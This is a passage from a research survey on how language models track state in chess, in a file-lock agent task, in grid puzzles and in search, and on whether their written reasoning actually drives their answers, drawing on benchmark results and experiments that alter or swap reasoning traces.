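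In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. The model received the correct board on every turn, so errors carried forward from earlier in the game cannot explain this pattern, even though it resembles drift. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised standard openings and became confused as positions grew more complex. A common mistake was to leave the king in check. Weak players probably face more checks because they are losing, and the number of retries did depend on the strength of the opponent. To reduce the effect of memorised openings, the team ran a second tournament in which games began from 20 different openings. The ranking and the pattern of retries barely changed. However, these openings consisted of only one move by each side and were chosen for their popularity, so the models probably knew how to continue them.

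*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) made the state even easier to get. The model had no move history, but on each turn it could retrieve the current board and the legal moves. Its opponent played random legal moves. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the 29 others won 0.7%. The others lost 71.9% of their games by failing to give a valid command or move within the allowed attempts, compared with 24.4% for the reasoning models. The best model, o3 at medium effort, won all 30 of its games, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games through invalid responses.

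Most of these losses are weak evidence about state tracking, since a model could look up everything it needed. They seem to come more from using the commands incorrectly. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so the model only had to choose a move, o4-mini's score at low effort rose from 73% to 97%, counting draws as half a win. Taking away the legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%. With 30 games in each condition, the rise to 87% could be chance.

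Studies also differ in what they count as an illegal move. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) includes answers that contain no readable move and moves that could refer to more than one piece. A model can therefore track the position of every piece correctly and still be scored as making an illegal move.

### ChessBench and the effect of a legal-move list

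*ChessBench* (2026) measures legality with a coherence score, the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. The ChessBench figures here come from an AI model's July 2026 summary of the leaderboard, so they are less reliable than the others in this section. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence (0.915), followed by GPT-5.5 (0.890), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.810) and Claude Fable 5 (0.764).

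Coherence combines two different quantities, but it can be roughly converted into the probability *p* that a single move is legal. If a model has 40 turns per game and *p* is the same for every move, coherence is *p*^40 × *p* = *p*^41. This gives a *p* of about 99.8% for GPT-5.4 and 99.3% for Claude Fable 5.

The rankings don't support very well the claim in the AI-written summary that models play weakly because they lose track of the board. GPT-5.4 had the cleanest record of legal moves, and its coherence was well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But Gemini had the best score for move quality (0.740) and the highest Elo rating (1149, compared with 1029 for GPT-5.4). In Elo, the usual chess rating system, a lead of 120 points means an expected score of about two thirds.

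The summary's main evidence is that providing a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But the list would help whether the model had lost track of the board or had tracked it correctly and misapplied the rules. Losing track of the board also can't explain every illegal move, because 27% of moves were still illegal when the model only had to copy one from the list. Those failures may be due to the answer format or to the model not using the list.

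### Tracking positions that exist only in the analysis

A model with a perfect view of the current board still has to track other boards when it looks ahead. In the position at the start of this section, it is White's turn, and White might consider this line:

1. The white bishop on b5 takes the knight on c6.
2. The black pawn on d7 takes the bishop, so it now stands on c6.
3. The white knight on f3 takes the pawn on e5. This is safe, because the black knight that guarded the pawn is gone.
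4. The black queen goes from d8 to d4, where it attacks both the knight on e5 and the pawn on e4.

White can save the knight but not the pawn, so Black wins back the pawn lost at step 3. The queen can reach d4 only because the pawn left d7 at step 2. A player who still imagines a pawn on d7 will think the queen is blocked and White has won a pawn without losing one in return. A player who forgets that the black knight is gone will think White loses a knight at step 3. In either case the real board has been in view throughout and White's next move is legal, so a checker that tests only legality will miss the mistake.

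The number of imagined positions grows quickly. With three candidate moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead produces 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions, many of them nearly identical.

In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 which piece stood on a given square and where that piece could move. The model named the piece correctly every time, and about 99% of the moves it listed were legal. Yet when it had to choose its own move from the same kind of position, 17.5% of its answers were not legal moves. It may have confused the real board with an imagined one, choosing moves that would be legal only later in a line it was considering. Cut-off answers and formatting errors could also account for some of the gap, and the questions about single squares included easy ones about empty squares.

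Puzzles depend more on looking ahead. Liu and colleagues used 1,008 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, gave the models the correct board before each move, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 14%, although it had also named every piece correctly in the earlier test. o3 solved 55.6%. Maia-1100, an engine built to play like a human amateur, solved 74.6%, and no language model beat it in games. Since reading the board was not the problem, Gemini must have failed to look ahead, misjudged the resulting positions, or run out of tokens.

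More written analysis seems to help. In the games Kolasani and colleagues ran, o4-mini made a serious blunder on 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium effort. This suggests that at least some of the positions the model imagines are accurate enough to be useful, although the extra text could also improve its judgement of the current board.

### Comparisons with human players

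Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. The model receives only the FEN line. Each position comes from a simulated game whose first six moves by each side were random, so memorised openings help little. Epoch AI also removed positions in which the best move was an obvious capture.

When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players each tried 20 of them. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The reported average times ranged from 2 to 7 minutes per puzzle. The puzzles given to the players were somewhat harder than the full set, as AI models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on them. So strong amateurs were well ahead of the best models of late 2025, though 20 puzzles is a small sample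 and the newest models may do much better.

An audit found that several Claude models often ran out of tokens in the original version before answering, which counted as a failure. In version 2, released in October 2026, the model has up to a million tokens per puzzle and is prompted for a move if it runs out. Scores were broadly similar to those in version 1. Like LongCoT's chess problems, these puzzles test only the final answer, so a model could choose a wrong move because it lost track of the position or because it tracked the position correctly but judged it poorly.

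Elo ratings mix even more abilities together. Kolasani and colleagues rated o3 at low effort 758 on chess.com's scale, which they describe as slightly above average. Saplin, in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. In games against an engine, Kolasani and colleagues also counted runs that ended because the model took too long, which happened more often at higher effort, so their ratings for models that think longer may be too low. Ratings from different benchmarks aren't comparable. For example, Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 on Lichess but 2220 in ChessArena.

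### Familiar boards and direct tests

Training on chess text can make a model look better at tracking state than it would on a new game. *Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rotating the board. A quarter turn doesn't change the value of a position without pawns, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction (castling aside). GPT-5.1's average error in evaluating positions was about 3.6 pawns on ordinary boards but more than 25 pawns in the rotation test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo were much more consistent. The rotation test used only endgames without pawns, which may be harder to evaluate even without rotation, so rotation may not explain the whole increase.

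Asking a model for the board instead of a move measures tracking more directly. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cooper, PGN-to-FEN, in which a model receives a list of moves and must give the exact final position. The task requires no judgement, and a model is very unlikely to guess the answer. Researchers could test the positions a model imagines in the same way, by having it write a FEN line after every move it considers. A checker could then apply the same moves to the true board and find the first square that differs.

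## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

A model could write the correct board after every move and still choose its next move without using what it wrote. Researchers test whether a model relies on its written state by changing the text and seeing what the model does next.

### Files whose locks change

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The model issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked.

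The model sees every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it was, but not whether that file is now locked. If beta.log started locked and the job has flipped it twice, it is locked again. Each lock is therefore a very short version of the two-cup problem from the theory section. The prompt always contains the full history of events and commands, and the model can also use a turn to check a lock.

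The experiment used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer with or without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file in which the file was locked:

| What the model writes and keeps | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| New reasoning each turn, only old commands kept | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
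| New reasoning each turn, old short replies kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| New reasoning each turn, all old reasoning kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning just before the command. Keeping old reasoning added little over eight turns but helped over sixteen turns, in which the job flipped seven locks. This model can work out any lock's state again from a few lines of history, unlike the MD5 model described earlier, which did much worse without its old reasoning.

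However, most of the violations without reasoning were not tracking errors. In 106 of the 112 that Qwen3-8B made on log files, the history had last listed the file as locked and no job had changed its lock since. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model about locks that had not changed, it nearly always answered correctly. It had the right state available and broke the rule anyway, so the fall in violations from 22.8% to about 2% overstates how much reasoning improved its state tracking.

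### Notes that go out of date

In a second, more direct test of tracking, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then had the job lock that file. Without new reasoning, the model wrongly moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when its old notes were in the prompt, but in only 10 when they were not.

Notes helped while they were still accurate. In another 75 cases, the model had correctly noted that a file was locked, and nothing had changed since. Keeping the notes reduced unsafe moves in these cases from 19 to 3.

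New reasoning corrected only some of the outdated notes, and Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the job had flipped that file's lock earlier in the episode. The model may have mistaken the new announcement for the old one, because the two are worded identically. When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run of the test. Dai and Fan's models had similar trouble counting identical symbols. These cases are harder than average, but they show that a model with a violation rate of 2% can still be poor at tracking the locks that do change.

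### Reasoning written for another history

To test whether the model acts on what it writes, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. They had the model reason about each history, then swapped the reasoning within each pair.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning. It moved the file in 43 of them when given reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked, even though the true history was still in the prompt. That is almost as often as it moved the file when it really was unlocked (45). The swap also affected Qwen3-8B when the job had flipped the lock once since the start, and the model moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B also acted on swapped reasoning when the lock had not changed. After a flip, it rarely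 moved the file with either reasoning, so the swap made little difference.

Changing only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in a finished trace had almost no effect on whether the model moved the file. One edited Qwen3.5-9B trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with the conclusion that the model should not touch it, and the model left it alone. The models seem to act on the plan at the end of the trace. The state written in the trace may shape that plan while the model is forming it, but matter much less afterwards.

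Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the reasoning altogether. On 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 49% with no reasoning, 47% with a row of dots as long as its own reasoning, and 6% with the reasoning itself. The dots helped little, as in the experiment mentioned in the theory section.

An accurate table of every file's lock and location lowered the rate only to 32%. It also made Qwen3-8B check less and move files more, so the number of violations rose from 21 to 32. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern, with rates of 40% without reasoning, 16% with the table and 4% with its own reasoning. Besides knowing the state, the model had to work out which commands the rules allowed in that state, and it did this much better when it reasoned in writing.

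*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced an intermediate result in a written multiplication and found that the final answer often changed to match the new value.

### When a planted error spreads

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that nine reasoning models usually recovered from changes to their written reasoning, which suggests that models don't always build on whatever is in the trace. The team cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and inserted a wrong step, a false fact, random characters, or the start of reasoning about another topic. The model then continued from there eight times. On nearly all problems, most of the continuations reached the right answer. The models did worst when the change came early, and the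 smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest.

Recovery made the traces longer. After a wrong step, seven of the nine models wrote 9% to 20% more than in the original trace. Unrelated encyclopedia text lengthened the traces by 53% to 665%. Models often expressed doubt just after the change, with phrases such as "Wait, no". Adding "Wait" after the change improved recovery considerably when the inserted text was off topic, but raised recovery from wrong steps by less than one percentage point, perhaps because there was little room for improvement.

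These results probably overstate how well models repair errors. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. A language model wrote the steps that were meant to be wrong, and some may have been correct. The paper's example of a wrong step correctly restates the problem.

Planted errors may also be easier to overcome than a model's own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into traces for school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 never corrected the mistake in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. When the models' unaltered reasoning ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. A model's own errors occur mostly on problems that are hard for it, whereas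 planted errors usually fall on problems it can solve.

The same type of error can lead to a wrong answer much more often on harder problems. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a model's correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a wrong number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. The size of the numerical error made little difference. On the easy problems, the model could reach the answer without relying on the altered step.

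Errors also do less harm when they don't bear on the calculation, as misleading statements in words caused a wrong answer in only 18.6% of cases on the same hard arithmetic. Across all of Gemma's tasks, errors spread more often when Jia and Mu placed them a quarter of the way through the solution (33.5%) than three-quarters of the way through (22.5%).

More capable models and models with reasoning training resist planted errors better. In the experiments by Jia and Mu, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors in 3% to 17% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 12% to 66% for an ordinary Llama model of similar size. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions containing a wrong calculation. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and large ones lost far less.

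A model is therefore most likely to repair an error when it can easily redo the step and can still reason further before it acts or answers. In the file-system swap, the model received a complete argument for the wrong action instead of an isolated mistake, and it had to issue a command immediately. Long state tracking also makes repair harder. Checking the 60th order of the cups is easy if the 59th is right, but if the 59th might also be wrong, the model may have to go back many steps to find a reliable order.

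### Common faults and harmful faults in puzzles

A fault that appears often in failed traces may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *TopoBench*, a benchmark of six kinds of grid puzzle. These include Bridges, in which the player joins numbered islands with the right number of bridges, and Undead, in which the player places monsters in a maze of mirrors so that the number visible from each edge matches a clue.

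GPT-5-mini labelled the faults in 750 DeepSeek V3.2 traces on five of the puzzles, with up to three labels per trace. In 76% of the 455 traces that failed, the model explicitly gave up or asked for a solver. This happened only after at least 22,000 tokens, so it was probably a result of earlier trouble. In 33% of the failed traces, the model changed how it represented the puzzle over time, and 12% had no complete answer.

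The team then tested four other faults by planting them. They gave the model the first 15% or so of a correct solution, altered it, and asked the model to finish the puzzle:

- For repeated reasoning, they added two wrong paths that the solution followed and then abandoned.
- For premature commitment, they replaced the correct start with a path that was wrong from the first move.
- For state-tracking failure, they changed one cell in each of the last three grids but left the list of moves intact.
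- For constraint forgetting, they added a move that broke the rules.

| Fault | Share of failed traces (%) | Change in accuracy when planted, Bridges (points) | Change in accuracy when planted, Undead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reasoning | 33 | −4.0 (not significant) | −5.7 (not significant) |
| Premature commitment | 32 | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| State-tracking failure | 18 | −7.8 (borderline) | −11.7 |
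| Constraint forgetting | 4 | −10.6 | −11.3 |

Constraint forgetting was rare, but on Undead it did as much harm as premature commitment, which was much more common. State-tracking failure was the most common fault in failed Bridges traces, at 47%, but planting it there had a smaller effect than planting either of the other two harmful faults.

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute this to which errors the model can notice. If the grid disagrees with the list of moves, the model can find the error by comparing them. If an illegal move is recorded consistently in both, the model can find it only by checking the move against the rules. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. On Bridges, the two effects differ by fewer than three points, or about eight puzzles in 300, and on Undead they are practically equal. The planted state error was also mild because the correct moves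 were still in the trace, whereas in a model's own trace the wrong state may be the only record it has.

The claim that repetition is harmless also needs qualifying. Adding correct moves of the same length as the wrong paths made no difference on either puzzle, but a random control of the same length significantly lowered accuracy on Undead, by 9 points.

The harm from premature commitment also depended on difficulty. On easy Bridges puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 94% after a wrong start and 92% after a correct one. A wrong start lowered accuracy from 82% to 43% on medium puzzles and from 32% to 8% on hard ones. The model could abandon a bad path when the puzzle was small, but usually not when there were many alternatives to search.

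In the last test, a program tracked the board for the model on 50 hard Bridges puzzles. When the program showed the board as a grid, accuracy fell from 40% to 26%, although nearly all the final boards were now valid. Adding a summary of how many bridges each island still needed raised accuracy to 42%, and a full set of such summaries raised it to 50%. The samples are small, and using the tools may have distracted the model. But as with the table of file locks, giving the model an accurate state was not enough when it still had to work out what followed from that state.

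### States inside the network

A model may also track a state without writing it down. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to output the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements, without any written reasoning. Each model learned one of two methods, depending largely on chance. The first is close to the pairing method described in the theory section. In the second, the model works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then uses a version of pairing to find the right one. The second method appears harder for models to carry out reliably.

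The researchers found no sign that the models followed the objects one rearrangement at a time. So a model may track state well internally without having a sequence of internal states that a checker could compare with the true ones.

They used probing and activation patching to establish this. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict the state from the network's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two different inputs and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. If the output changes accordingly, the copied activity helped to produce it.

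The difference matters for the small chess models mentioned earlier, because finding the pieces' locations with a probe does not show that the model uses them to choose a move. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model gave the wrong value for a variable, a probe could still read the correct value from the model's last layer 74% of the time. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where some activity affected the answer although probes could barely read the count from it.

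A probe can succeed even on representations that don't track state. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) showed that fixed word vectors, which assign each word the same numbers in every context, pass several of the controls that probing studies had relied on. In the file-lock experiments, probes of Qwen3-8B identified the locks with 79% accuracy, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 77%.

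Asking the model about the state has similar limits. Mouseli and Moayedi compared how strongly Qwen3-8B favoured the answer "locked" for different files. Without reasoning, the model ranked a locked file above an unlocked one 99% of the time if neither had changed since the history last stated whether it was locked. If the job had flipped the locks an odd number of times since then, accuracy fell to 28%, worse than guessing, because the model favoured the outdated value. With the model's own reasoning in the prompt, that figure rose to 77%. Patching also showed that the model's answer about a lock and its decision to move the file depended on different parts of the prompt, so a correct answer about the state is weak evidence that the next action will take the state into account.

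## Why search needs an accurate state

When a model searches, it repeatedly works out which states it can reach from the current one, tests whether any of them is the goal, and rules out branches that can't reach the goal. If it has the state wrong at any of these steps, its conclusions apply to a different problem and may be false for the one it has to solve.

A three-letter puzzle shows how this can happen. The task is to turn BCA into ABC by swapping neighbours, and the shortest solution is to swap positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 2. Suppose that a model tries 1 and 2 first, gets CBA, and writes that it is going back to the start. Its next line, however, continues from CBA:

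| What the model writes | Order if it had gone back | Order it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Start | BCA | BCA |
| Swap 1 and 2 | CBA | CBA |
| Go back | BCA | CBA |
| Swap 2 and 3 | BAC | CAB |
| Swap 1 and 2 | ABC | ACB |

The model rejects the branch because ACB is not the goal, but the branch does solve the puzzle. The model makes every swap correctly, and its only error is failing to return to the earlier state. Under the definition in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), backtracking requires restoring an earlier valid state, so the model never backtracks, although it writes that it has.

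The same error can also make the model accept a wrong answer. If it goes on to swap positions 2 and 3, it reaches ABC and will output a solution. That solution is wrong if it lists only the three swaps since the supposed return, because they turn BCA into ACB. Listing all four swaps, including the one the model supposedly undid, gives a correct solution that is twice as long as necessary.

Wrong rejections are harder to catch than wrong acceptances. Carrying out a proposed solution shows whether it works, but a rejected branch leaves no answer to test, and nothing prompts a model that relies on its own record to revisit it. In chess or the 8-puzzle, a wrong state may lead to an illegal move, which would reveal the error. That can't happen in this puzzle, because the same two swaps are legal in every arrangement.

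Searching longer can increase the risk of accepting a wrong solution. If each bad candidate has a 1% chance of looking like a solution, a search through 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. The same problem affects agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. As *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains, a planner can exploit the model's errors and assign high value to plans that would never succeed in reality.

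### Systematic search and wandering

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, define formally what a good search requires. In their definition, a problem consists of a set of states, a rule for which states lead directly to which others, a starting state and a set of goals. A dead end is a state, other than a goal, from which the solver can't directly reach anything new. A search is systematic if its trace has three properties:

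- Validity: every transition obeys the rule.
- Effectiveness: the trace reaches at least one goal.
- Necessity: every state contributes, so that removing it would make the trace invalid or lose a goal or a dead end.

The three-letter trace isn't effective, since it never reaches ABC. But a checker that looks only at the orders would count it as valid, because BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB is a series of legal swaps. To find the error, the checker also has to read the model's claim that it went back. The definition of validity has a gap too, because, taken literally, it makes a real jump back over several states invalid unless the rule allows returns to earlier states.

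Lu and colleagues describe eight types of error, two of which are direct failures to keep the state accurate. In incorrect backtracking, the model tries to return to an earlier decision point but restores an inconsistent or outdated state, as in the three-letter puzzle. In state staleness, the model keeps reasoning from a state that its own actions have changed. For example, one model that had to group points by repeatedly merging the nearest clusters built new clusters from points it had already merged into others. A series of illegal actions followed.

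An ordinary search program avoids incorrect backtracking by keeping a stack, a list of the states it still has to return to, with the latest on top. A language model has only its text, which contains many states besides the right one. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is a cause of models' backtracking errors.

Other errors waste effort but leave the state intact. In the 24 game, the player combines four numbers to make 24. One model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 more than once and still found a solution.

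Lu and colleagues also calculate how often a search succeeds if the model sometimes leaves out a branch. The search tree splits in two at every level down to depth *d*, and *m* of its end points are solutions. At each decision point, the model has probability *q* of leaving nothing out. It finds a particular solution if it leaves nothing out at the *d* − 1 decision points on the way, which has probability *q*^(*d*−1). The chance of missing all *m* solutions is then (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*, so the chance of finding at least one is

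1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

With *q* = 0.95 and *m* = 10, the model succeeds about 99% of the time at depth 20 but only 39% of the time at depth 60. The model would therefore look almost perfect on a benchmark of depth-20 problems. A wrong state can have the same effect as the omitted branches that the formula describes. In the three-letter puzzle, for example, the model crossed off a branch it had never visited.

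The formula treats the routes to the *m* solutions as independent, but routes through a tree share their upper decisions. Suppose the routes to the ten solutions at depth 20 share their first ten decisions and then separate. One omission in the shared part makes the model miss all ten solutions. The chance of avoiding this is 0.95^10, so the model succeeds about 60% of the time instead of 99%. A wandering search can therefore fail on fairly shallow problems too.

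Lu and colleagues asked six models, up to OpenAI's o3, to write out every distinct order of a list with repeated items. The share of orders that the models found fell as the number of possible orders grew, and it fell sooner for smaller models. This is roughly what the formula predicts, but the decline may have other causes. Writing out all 5,040 orders of seven different items takes 35,280 tokens at one token per item, and three of the models were allowed only 32,768. The share found also doesn't show how many of the omissions came from wrong states. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it used programs to check puzzle solutions. On harder puzzles, models made illegal moves, got stuck in loops and referred to parts of the state that did not exist.

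### Right answers after invalid traces

If written search needs accurate states, correct answers should follow valid traces. The best evidence against this comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example included a record of A*, a standard search algorithm, solving the maze.

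A* keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly picks the open cell with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal, closes that cell, and adds its free neighbours to the list. The traces record these operations in a fixed format, so a program can replay them and find any illegal one, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that was never open.

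Models trained on correct traces often wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. On mazes with randomly placed walls, about a fifth of the correct answers followed an invalid trace, compared with 14.5% in Chapra and colleagues' benchmark. On mazes that needed longer traces than any in training, nearly half did.

This test is strict because a single faulty operation invalidates the whole trace. A model that gets 99.9% of operations right will write a valid trace of 500 operations only 61% of the time. The most common fault was a line the program couldn't parse, which doesn't necessarily mean the model had lost track of the maze.

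In the next experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on mazes that were each paired with the trace of a different maze, but kept each maze's own correct path as the answer. These models wrote out a search of some other maze and then usually gave a correct path through the one in the prompt, which strict scoring can't explain. The table compares these models with those trained on correct traces, before and after reinforcement learning. "Wilson" mazes are named after the algorithm that generates them and contain no loops.

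| Mazes | Training traces | Correct answers before (%) | Correct answers after (%) | Share of correct answers with a valid trace, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1, 98.2 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0, 0 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1, 43.4 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0, 0 |

A model trained on Wilson mazes without any traces solved only 10%, so even irrelevant traces helped a lot. Reinforcement learning made all the models more accurate but did little to make their traces more valid. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, correct answers with a valid trace fell from about 46 to 39 per 100 mazes, while those with an invalid trace rose from 11 to 50.

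A trace about another maze cannot show which way to turn in this one, so the models trained on swapped traces must have found the path some other way, either in their internal computation or while writing the path one cell at a time. Text that reads like a search therefore need not be the process that produced the answer. Because the written search did not solve the maze, this result is not evidence that a search can succeed with wrong states.

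### What carries over to larger models

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. It solved at least 98% of new Wilson mazes whether its training included correct traces, swapped traces or none. On a harder type of maze with long corridors, it solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with none. When trained on correct traces, it produced a valid trace before every correct answer on both types of maze.

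They conclude that their findings can generalise to pre-trained models, because training on swapped traces greatly improved accuracy over the original model, which solved about 1% of the mazes. But training without traces did just as well, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces helped on mazes with long corridors, but the model trained without traces did best on cave-like ones, with 61.5% against 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped ones. Even after training on correct traces, only about a third of the correct answers there followed a valid trace.

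*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows more clearly when the content of the trace matters. They trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems of up to 15 arithmetic operations. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others, so a program can check every step of a solution. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and a model that always answers zero scores about 15%.

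| Training traces | Correct, up to 15 operations (%) | Correct, exactly 15 (%) | Correct, 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |

With swapped traces, the models solved nearly every problem with up to four operations and 30% of those with eleven. On the longest problems, they did barely better than a model that always answers zero. They could apparently solve short problems without written steps but needed intermediate results from the right problem to solve long ones, as the theory of written steps would predict.

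The model trained on shuffled traces, which had some words out of order, did as well as the model trained on correct ones, even though none of the traces it wrote passed the checks. Most of the intermediate results were probably still available to the model. With heavier shuffling (30%), accuracy on the longest problems fell to 27.8%.

Even with training on correct traces, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems followed an invalid trace. Some of these were probably luck. Out of every 100 of these problems, about 18 had a correct answer and an invalid trace, and 42 had a wrong answer. If nearly all the wrong answers also followed invalid traces, and an invalid trace leads to the right answer 15% of the time by chance, luck accounts for about 9 of the 18. A trace is also invalid if the model uses the wrong quantity but that quantity happens to have the right value.

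No one can check the traces of large reasoning models this thoroughly, because the traces are in ordinary language. But in the file-lock experiments, Qwen3-8B often acted on reasoning written for a different history, so its decisions depended on what the text said. For long tasks that a model can't do immediately, the results for word problems are probably a better guide than those for mazes.

### States in another form

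Researchers disagree about whether to read traces as reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that traces may resemble human reasoning only because the models have learned to imitate human writing. They consider reading traces as reasoning misleading and dangerous, and cite an experiment in which people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled, even though an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open mathematical problem in May 2026.

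*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the real reasoning happens in the network's internal activity, but accepts that visible steps can be essential in tasks that need explicit intermediate computation. Long state tracking seems to be such a task. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) favours the view that written steps help because of their content rather than the extra computation, which is consistent with the experiments that replaced reasoning with dots.

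A trace could also contain an accurate state in a form that readers misunderstand. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The whiteboard has to hold everything the person needs for the next round, but the notes may be in a private code. The paper's example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), each of which depends on all the earlier ones. The program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead and subtract 10 whenever it reads a number back, without losing any information. A checker that took the numbers literally would mark every one as wrong.

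This is a good reason to interpret validity scores carefully, but search still needs an accurate state. If a model consistently wrote CBA to represent BCA, its later swaps would be correct once decoded, and it would find the solution. The search depends on the state the model uses, whatever it writes. Models that learned from ordinary text probably use words mostly in their ordinary sense, though training that rewards only final answers doesn't particularly encourage them to keep doing so.

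Models can also revise their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer to a multiple-choice question a model favoured at each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and then switched to another, and accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. But switching answers is different from returning to an earlier state, so this is only weak evidence that models can search internally through a long series of positions.

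### Noticing a wrong state

A model might make a mistake but fix it before it does any harm. A right final answer doesn't prove that the model fixed the mistake, because a model can also reach the right answer without ever mentioning the mistake, as Jia and Mu note.

Errors in a search are especially hard to notice because most branches fail anyway. A wrong sum may contradict something else in the problem, but a wrongly rejected branch looks just like a correctly rejected one. Correcting the state also doesn't undo the conclusions drawn from it. If the model in the three-letter puzzle realises at the end that it was working from the wrong order, it also has to withdraw its rejection of the branch. In a longer search, it would have to reconsider every conclusion it has reached since the error.

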